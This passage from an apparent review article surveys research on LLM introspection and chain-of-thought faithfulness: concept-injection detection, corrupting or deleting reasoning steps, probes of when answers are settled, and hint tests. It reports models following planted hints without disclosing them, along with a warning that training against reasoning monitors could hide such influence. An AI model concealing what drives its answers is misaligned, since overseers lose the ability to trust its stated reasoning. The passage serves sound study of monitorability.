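A model can also find evidence about its internal states in the prompt. In a 2025 experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a measurement of a model's internal states. They showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model succeeded, but it may not have needed to monitor those states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the numbers that stand for each word before the first layer processes them. It also reports that when the labels were based on an arbitrary pattern in the internal states, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the models'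 accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

### Detecting injected concepts

Experimenters can rule out such clues by changing a model's internal states without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's internal state on a prompt about dust and subtracted the average state for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's states while it answered, a technique called *concept injection*. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

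Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. This dependence must be internal, which excludes the temperature example. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, and not merely have an impulse to say a word. A model with an injected impulse to say "love" might begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having recognised anything beforehand. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model said it had detected an injection before naming the concept. The experiments thus provide only indirect evidence for the last condition.

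At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. These results are hard to explain as guesses based on the text, though Lindsey warns that other details in the reports, such as how the thought felt, may be invented.

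In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the network's states from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that Claude consulted stored states from earlier passes to judge whether it had meant the word, which an outsider who saw only the text could not do. An experimenter can therefore make the model claim a choice it never made, as in the choice-blindness experiments with people.

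Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar ability in an openly available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored states. It almost always answered no at first, but its detection rate rose sharply when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. Even without the document, "yes" became more likely in the later layers after an injection, then less likely again in the last few. The network may therefore contain information about itself that it doesn't report by default.

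According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that suppressing the internal patterns behind refusals made Gemma 3 27B detect many more injections. This fits the idea that models learn during training to deny such abilities. But prompting has inconsistent effects. The document that helped Qwen lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%.

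*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two much larger open models with 821 concepts. The table compares the results.

| Model | Condition | Detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Best layer and strength | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | With document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
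| Gemma 3 27B | Unmodified | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. The figure for Claude counts only trials in which it also named the concept correctly, while the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are the probabilities it assigned to answering "yes".

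Lederman and Mahowald found that models could often detect that a concept had been injected but not identify it. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, with the model really detecting something unusual and then making up what it was. Some of the reported detections may also reflect a tendency to agree with odd questions. At one setting, the model under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

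Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence that models can tell which concept was injected. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose from a list of nine concepts, its internal probabilities in the later layers matched the injected concept well above chance for several of them. With the best prompt, they matched almost every time for "programming", but never for "cats" or "bread". The researchers accept that the injected concept may have persisted in the network and favoured the matching item on the list, without the model recognising it as injected.

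### What the models detect

*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions whether models that pass the usual detection test recognize injections or only notice that something is odd. Every injection trial in that test is unusual, so noticing the oddness is enough to pass. The paper added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the usual test, often called these trials injections too. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

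The paper also argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a network grew unusually large. Its message would correctly report something an outsider couldn't see, but nobody would say the program was reflecting on its own states. This is a demanding standard, and someone who wants a warning about tampering may not care how the model produces it. That standard matters more to people who hope that a model able to detect an injection can also explain its reasons.

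*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives grounds for doubting that hope. The researchers injected a pattern into one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. A fully pretrained version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. But a simple classifier that read one of the network's internal states was right 99.1% of the time, and the same method was right 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, while the reasons for an ordinary answer may leave nothing so obvious. The model's success also depended heavily on the details of the test, and its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the pattern six layers later.

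### Whether automatic processes can be reported

Models can report some things they haven't written down, so the prediction that they can't report any is too strong. They can report random preferences that they learned only from examples, and they sometimes detect an internal change that appears nowhere in the text. People can similarly report some of their automatic thinking.

The evidence suggests that models can report their choice weights after training, and with some accuracy even before it. But these weights are lasting preferences, and a model can report them, or detect an injection, without being able to trace the steps of a single computation, such as Claude's addition of 36 and 59. We don't yet know whether training could teach models to describe how they reached a particular answer in a single pass. To find out, researchers would have to train a model to describe methods they had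 traced inside its network, then test it on problems where its real method differs from the one people learn at school.

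## Whether written reasoning determines the answer on easy and hard tasks

When a model writes its reasoning before it answers, researchers can change that reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If written reasoning matters more on deliberative tasks, these changes should affect answers more on hard problems than on easy ones. They usually do, but with many exceptions. A task can also be hard for a model without needing serial steps.

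### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

In one test, they cut each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option.

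The table shows results for five of the eight sets. A score of 0 means the change to the text never altered the answer, and higher scores mean it altered the answer more often.

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
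| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's written reasoning affected its answers most on algebra and hardly at all on easy science. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on its reasoning when it was less able to answer correctly without it. But on LogiQA the reasoning changed many answers and barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it made the model less accurate.

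To compare models of different sizes, they used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. They also tested addition, varying the difficulty by asking for the sum of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models changed their answers less often, and models of the same size changed them less often on easier sums.

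Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't help the model, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. The benefit therefore apparently came from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computation or a code hidden in the wording. Some newer models do gain from filler tokens, so this can't be assumed of every model.

### Whether the measure tracks accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, objected that the simpler measure treats getting the same answer with and without reasoning as a sign of unfaithfulness, when the model may just be good at the task. If a model is right 96% of the time either way, as on ARC Easy, both answers must be right, and therefore the same, on at least 92% of the questions. The measure will then make the model's reasoning look unfaithful regardless of what the reasoning contains.

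Weak models can also look unfaithful for a trivial reason. A model that always chooses option A will give the same answer with and without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by calculating

*U* / *N*,

where *U* is how often the answer stays the same when the model reasons first, and *N* is how often the model picks the same letter after the researchers shuffle the options. The corrected measure was closely related to accuracy. Across models and test sets, a straight line relating the two accounted for 74% of the variation, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected measure. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use the rate of changed answers to judge faithfulness.

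However, the correction creates some of this relationship. With four options, a model that is always right picks the same letter after shuffling only about a quarter of the time, because the right answer usually moves. Its *U* is 1 and its *N* is about 0.25, so it scores about 4, while the model that always chooses A scores 1. The 74% is therefore weaker evidence against the original measure than it seems, though the problem with very accurate models remains.

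They also repeated the addition test with three sizes of Llama 2. If difficulty matters, the model that changes its answers most should be larger for three-digit sums than for two-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers most for both, but they acknowledge that three sizes may be too few to show a difference.

The measure is better for showing whether a task is deliberative for a model than whether the model uses its reasoning. To test whether the model uses its reasoning, an experimenter has to change the reasoning itself.

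### Corrupting one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this on a larger scale with Google's Gemma-2-9B. Their procedure was as follows:

1. The model answers a question. The researchers keep its response only if the answer is correct and the reasoning has at least three steps.
2. They corrupt one step. For example, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" becomes "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12".
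3. They delete everything after that step and make the model continue.
4. They classify what happens. The model may ignore the error and say there are 8 apples, point out that the problem said 3, or carry the error through and answer 12.

This produced 21,238 continuations. Gemma carried the error through in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Its accuracy on the original questions was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so it carried errors through more often on the test sets where it was less accurate. The rate also depended on where the error appeared in the chain.

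Ignoring an error proved hard to distinguish from correcting it. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify the continuations, and the share of correct answers it classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. The instructions did not affect how often Gemma carried the error through, so that rate is more dependable.

The kind of error also differed between test sets. The researchers altered numbers and arithmetic operations on GSM8K, but inserted false statements on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The comparison between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is fairer because the same five kinds of false statement were used on both. Each kind carried through to the answer more often on BIG-Bench Hard, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

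Subjects within MMLU make an even better comparison because all the questions have the same format. Gemma carried the error through in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where it was 93% accurate. The rate was 52.2% in college mathematics, where Gemma was 36% accurate, and 53.7% in global facts.

The global facts questions are hard because the model may lack the facts, not because they take many steps. A model that lacks a country's literacy rate may simply accept a confident sentence about it. The figure for global facts comes from only 54 continuations. Across MMLU, asserting the wrong answer outright worked much better than contradicting a premise (31.0% against 8.5%). This suggests that some of the effect is deference to a confident claim, whereas in a serial calculation the model needs the result of the corrupted step to continue.

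The results within BIG-Bench Hard don't correspond closely to how serial a task is either. Gemma carried the error through only 18.5% of the time when keeping track of objects as people swapped them, which is a serial task, but 85.1% of the time when judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

### The matched arithmetic comparison

Jia and Mu tested both kinds of error on GSM8K and on a harder set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error. The table shows how often Gemma carried the error through to its answer.

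| Kind of error | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

When the researchers altered the calculation itself, the error was about sixteen times as likely to carry through to the answer on the harder problems as on the easy ones. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it. We would expect this if Gemma could redo the easy sums but had to rely on its written results for the hard ones.

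On the same hard problems, false statements carried through to the answer less than a third as often as altered calculations. In two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions, altered numbers carried through only 16.2% and 18.9% of the time. The 64.5% rate therefore shows how much Gemma relied on numbers in hard arithmetic, and wouldn't apply to every sentence it wrote or to hard tasks in general.

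Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the "explained deviance" to difficulty. Deviance measures how badly a model fits the data. Adding the kind of error to their model reduced deviance by 29.4, adding difficulty reduced it by a further 3,567.0, and letting the two interact reduced it by another 13.8, so difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the total reduction. That percentage leaves out the variation the model didn't explain, so it doesn't mean that difficulty determines the outcome in 98.8% of cases. Their measure of difficulty was also just a ranking of four groups of tasks, so any other difference between the groups could count as difficulty.

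### Other models and doubtful labels

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models. The table shows how often each one carried the error through, with its accuracy on the original questions in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
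| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, but it followed errors more often because it was less accurate. In the matched comparison, it followed altered calculations about 12% of the time on GSM8K and 78% on the harder arithmetic. But accuracy alone doesn't predict these rates. Llama got almost half of the GSM8K problems wrong, yet it followed errors less often there than Gemma did on MMLU, where Gemma was much more accurate than Llama was on GSM8K.

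The DeepSeek model is a small model that learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It rarely followed errors, even on GSM8K, where it was right only 38.5% of the time. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its work. But they altered only the numbered steps it wrote after its thinking section. If the model could still read that section, it could have recovered the answer from there.

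The analysis included only responses that were correct to begin with, which affects hard tasks most. Gemma's 36% accuracy in college mathematics isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its correct answers there were probably lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance could change. But the model tended to repeat more of the altered words when it went wrong than when it ignored them, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

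The labels for BIG-Bench Hard are also doubtful. Two people read 35 continuations that the researchers' rule had classed as carrying the error through, and judged that in 40% of them the model had ignored the error and answered correctly. The automatic scoring had apparently misread answers given as words or option letters. In a small random sample, human labels lowered the rate of carried-through errors on BIG-Bench Hard from 44% to 24%. This was still higher than on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), so the order of the three sets did not change.

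All three models are small by current standards. The experiment also measures difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so it can't separate a task's inherent difficulty from the model's competence at it. Whether a task is deliberative for a particular model depends partly on that competence.

### Altering the network instead of the text

When an experimenter alters a written step, the model can detect the resulting inconsistency and may react to it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore compared editing the text with changing the network's internal states. The prompt listed links between made-up names, and the model had to follow two to six of them, writing down each name it reached.

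In the text test, they replaced one of these names and let the model continue. In the internal test, they left the text unchanged but replaced the network's states at that name with states from a run in which the model had written a different name. If the model was using the name, its answer should change to the one that the different name led to.

With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted after 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of internal edits. The gap was largest on the shortest chains, falling from about 20 percentage points with two links to 7 with six. Text edits may therefore make the answer seem more dependent on the written reasoning than it is, especially on easy problems.

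Longer chains didn't make the answer depend more on the written steps. After internal edits, Qwen3-4B gave the exact answer predicted 75% to 79% of the time at every length. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six. Some of that fall may come from mistakes later in the chain, which would also change the final answer. Still, the task is clearly serial, and the model that found it harder relied less on its written steps as the chains got longer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only these two models, so it's hard to say how common the pattern is.

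### When the answer becomes available

Researchers can also ask how early in the reasoning a model has settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions need only recall, and the hardest part of GPQA. At each point in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

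- A *probe*, a small classifier that they had trained on the network's internal states, predicted the answer from those states.
- They interrupted the model and forced it to answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the reader can, the reasoning may be performative. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved together.

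The researchers summarised this by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and the reader rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. A difference near zero means that the two improved at about the same rate, but one could still be more accurate, and the probe stayed somewhat ahead even on GPQA. The contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose reasoning still seemed partly performative on GPQA.

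In one MMLU question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. In another question, about the output of a line of Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the model noticed that the question was about Python 3.

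Part of the gap comes from the reader's task. The researchers let the reader say that the text hadn't yet reached an answer, to keep it from solving the question itself. The comparison therefore shows when the text reaches an answer, which a reader who knew the subject might have guessed much sooner.

Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, using the MMLU questions. The probe was accurate very early in the full model's reasoning (671 billion parameters). In the smallest model (1.5 billion), it began near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. But the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters hardly differed.

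### Moments of backtracking

Reasoning models often write "wait" and reconsider. If they did this when they had already decided on an answer, the text would overstate their uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These responses contained 0.020 moments of backtracking, sudden realisation or reconsideration per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

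Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking reflects real uncertainty. Their figures support a weaker claim, because backtracking was less than half as common in confident responses but still occurred in them. It also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to backtrack shortly after the prediction shifted, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, backtracking tended to come before the shift, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift. Backtracking is therefore some evidence that a model was unsure about a question, but it doesn't reliably show when the model changed its mind.

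### Early commitment on hard problems

Other experiments also find performative reasoning on hard problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three models on difficult mathematics, logic and science. They excluded each model's responses to questions it could answer correctly without reasoning, so the model had needed most of the remaining chains of thought. They then cut each chain off after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and stayed high afterwards.

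The position of that sentence depended more on the model than on the test. Gemma 4 26B's answer was typically settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B's after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues contrast this with *Reasoning Theater*, which found an effect of difficulty. The two results are compatible, though, because Scalena and colleagues didn't test simple recall and had removed the questions that didn't require reasoning.

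They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition mathematics. Altering a fifth of the numbers up to the decisive sentence left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same change after it. The tests weren't quite equal, because the model still had the correct earlier working in the second one. But a chain of thought can evidently be necessary for an answer and still end with a long stretch that contributes little.

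Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a pattern that fits the simple account less well. Across nine models and seven test sets, they estimated at each step how likely the model was to give the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing after the estimate had stopped changing.

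Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more. We might expect the opposite if needing to reason made the text a better record of the model's progress. However, the measure concerns only timing, so a model could use every early step to find the answer and still score badly because it spent a page checking the answer before stating it. Li and colleagues also counted the model as committed once it gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. That is a low threshold, but they report similar results for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5.

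### Deleting one sentence at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. *Step necessity* is the share of deletions that change the answer. The table gives some results for judging whether film reviews are positive, GSM8K and medical exam questions.

| Model | Film reviews | GSM8K | Medical questions |
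|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% | – |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 15.7% | 48% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2% | 6.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% | – |

These figures have no simple relationship to task difficulty. On GSM8K, most models' answers hardly depended on any single sentence of their reasoning, but those of DeepSeek-R1-32B and o4-mini apparently did. Grok-4 depended on single sentences most for medical questions and o4-mini least. Kimi-K2.5 had a necessity of 39% when sorting news stories by topic, far higher than on arithmetic. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high values to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

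Kimi's result on GSM8K is the most instructive. The model answered only 2% of the problems correctly without reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting any one sentence of the reasoning almost never changed the answer. The model clearly needed the reasoning as a whole, so low step necessity can't mean that it ignored the reasoning. Two sentences may both include the fact that there are 8 apples, in which case the model can lose one and still get the number from the other.

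Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for the lowest scores, but their inference is mistaken. They reason that if a response contains *k* separate routes to the answer, deleting a sentence disrupts at most one of them, so necessity should be no more than 1/*k*. They infer that a necessity of 0.1% would take at least 1,000 routes, when the inequality implies at most 1,000. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because whichever sentence is deleted, one route still leads to the answer.

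The high scores for o4-mini also call for caution. When given a film review and only one sentence of its own reasoning, the model repeated its original verdict just 1.6% of the time. There were only two possible verdicts, so even guessing should have matched about half the time. Perhaps the researchers' program often couldn't find an answer in the model's output, which would also raise its step necessity.

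They also wrote artificial tasks to see what makes single sentences matter. For three models with low scores, necessity was 28% to 35% on reviews that mixed praise and criticism, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with one clear cue. On chains of arithmetic, it was 18%, 7% and 43%. Individual sentences therefore mattered more for weighing conflicting evidence than for serial calculation in two of the three models. In a fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, almost every sentence seemed to matter even when the review had one obvious cue.

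### From text to answer and from computation to text

Cutting, corrupting or deleting written reasoning shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it accurately describes the computation behind the answer. A model might add 5 and 3 internally, write "5 + 3 = 8", and answer 8 whatever an experimenter does to that line. The line would then be a correct account of what the model did, even though it didn't affect the answer. Jia and Mu accept that a model can ignore a corrupted step and still have reasoned faithfully in this sense.

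Written reasoning that affects the answer can still be misleading. In the earlier medical example, corrupting a unit conversion would change the diagnosis, but it wouldn't reveal that the patient's age had also mattered or why the model had considered one disease and not another. Probes of the network's internals show when an answer is available, but they don't show how the model arrived at it.

To learn whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation, researchers have to change the computation and read what the model then writes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with decisions about whether to use an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the network's internal states, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed those states towards the opposite decision, the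 model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended a face they hadn't chosen.

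## Whether written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Researchers use hint tests to look for causes that a chain of thought leaves out, which editing the text can't reveal. They plant a cue and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Models usually mention a cue that takes work to use, but they mention one they can simply copy much less reliably, even when the question is hard.

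### Counting switches and mentions

Miles Turpin and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2023. They gave models questions from BIG-Bench Hard and added features that should have made no difference, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. They then compared similar cases that differed in one such feature, and found that it changed the final answers although the chains of thought never mentioned it. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if answers depended only on the written reasoning, cases with roughly the same reasoning should have had the same answer, so some of the feature's effect must not have come through that reasoning.

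A simple count shows how later tests work. Suppose a model answers 400 questions with four options each. A researcher then asks every question again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", always pointing to an option the model didn't choose the first time. The results might be:

- 240 answers stay the same.
- 120 switch to the hinted option, and in 60 of these cases the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason.
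- 40 switch to one of the two remaining options.

Models acknowledged the hint in 60 of the 120 switches to the hinted answer, an uncorrected rate of 50%. But models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of those switches would have happened without a hint. About 20 switches went to each of the two remaining options, which no hint pointed to. This suggests that about 20 of the 120 switches were due to chance and the hint caused about 100. If all 60 acknowledgements belong to those 100, the corrected rate is about 60%.

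Researchers can also report how often a hint changes the answer without being mentioned. In this example, the model switched 60 times without mentioning the hint, and subtracting the 20 chance switches leaves 40 out of 400, or 10 percentage points. Both corrections assume that chance switches are spread evenly over the options. That assumption fails when the hint is right, because a model that tries a question again is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Most tests therefore use wrong hints.

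*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of about 30,000 runs with a written hint. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the chain of thought relied on the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%). Young counted every switch as an effect of the hint, but some may have had other causes, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

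The measured rate depended heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and used other models to judge unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints from a professor, this method gave 97.3%, while Claude's judgments gave 53.9%. Most chains evidently mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that the answer hadn't depended on the professor's opinion. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Young obtained 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025. Young used more explicit hints and looser criteria, and DeepSeek's model may have changed between the two studies.

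### Hard questions and laborious hints

A task in a hint test can be difficult because the question is hard or because the hint takes work to use. For example, a graduate-level chemistry question is hard, but if a tag in the prompt gives the answer as B, the hint is easy to use because the model only has to copy the letter. An easy question might instead come with a hint that takes several steps of arithmetic to decode.

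The argument from serial depth applies only to the second kind of difficulty, because copying a letter never takes more than one pass. Even if the model has to write a lot to solve the chemistry problem, the tag can influence the answer separately, as the patient's age did in the medical example.

### Simple and complex hints

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues compared two kinds of hint, using Gemini models and questions from GPQA. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a block of data around the question. A complex hint gave a rule for calculating the wrong answer, which the models couldn't reliably do without writing out the steps. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports that the models followed simple hints far more often than chance and frequently didn't say so. They followed complex hints only about as often as chance, and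 when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did a similar study that August, giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. METR found that if a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text "almost always" contained enough for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Detection is a more lenient standard than acknowledgement, because a monitor can recognise a calculation that matches the clue even if the text gives no reason for it.

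Dhoot and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 models from six families. They gave each model 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer, so that it wouldn't follow a hint just because it didn't know the answer. Dhoot quoted one complex hint in the LessWrong post that first reported the results. It numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23 and D is 3. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C.

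All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance. The rate at which models followed a simple hint without mentioning it, after subtracting chance, ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this rate fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The highest rate among complex-hint results was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, but that model received a different complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

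These results support the weak claim that models report work they had to do in text, but they are less conclusive than they look, partly because the judge applied different standards to simple and complex hints. The reasoning had to refer to the planted answer or rely on it if the hint was simple, but only had to perform the calculation if the hint was complex. Reasoning that included "(23 + 3) mod 4 = 2" could therefore count as disclosing the hint without stating that this result decided the answer.

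The researchers also couldn't tell whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less inclined to use them. The first explanation is unlikely, because nearly every model decoded nearly every hint correctly when the researchers told it to and let it reason. Models may be less inclined to rely on an answer they have to work out from a puzzle, and perhaps solving the question itself is just as easy.

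### Writing out hints without needing to

To test whether the need to write out reasoning explains the difference, Dhoot and colleagues wrote five families of complex hints at three levels each. They measured this need by subtracting each model's accuracy at decoding a hint immediately from its accuracy with a chain of thought. A score near 1 means the model could decode the hint only by writing out its reasoning, and a score near 0 means it could decode the hint immediately.

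The scores depended heavily on the model. Hints that required multiplying large numbers scored at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 and between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5, while most other models had to write out their reasoning. Most models could solve small logic puzzles without written reasoning, but OLMo3-32B's accuracy without it fell from 83% to 28% to 4% as the puzzles got harder.

The levels didn't always measure difficulty well. One multiplication hint involves finding the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. That remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so five-digit numbers would be no harder for a model that uses this shortcut.

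For every family of hints, including those a model could decode at once, each model used the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. If models wrote out hints only when they had to, they should have used the easy ones without mentioning them, so need can't fully explain why models mention complex hints more often. A hint that looks like a sum may prompt a model to do the sum in writing. The researchers suggest that training has made this a habit, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

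### Stating the answer or giving an equation

Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, varied more gradually how much work the hint required. They gave the model problems without answer options and told it that a professor had given the definitive answer, written as a plain number, an expression with two operations or an expression with four. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint when the hint was correct. AIME is a mathematics competition, GSM-Hard contains word problems and MATH-500 covers more advanced mathematics.

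| Model | Problems | Plain answer | Two operations | Four operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AIME | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | GSM-Hard | 0% | 26% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AIME | 0% | 78% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GSM-Hard | 11% | 92% | 89% |
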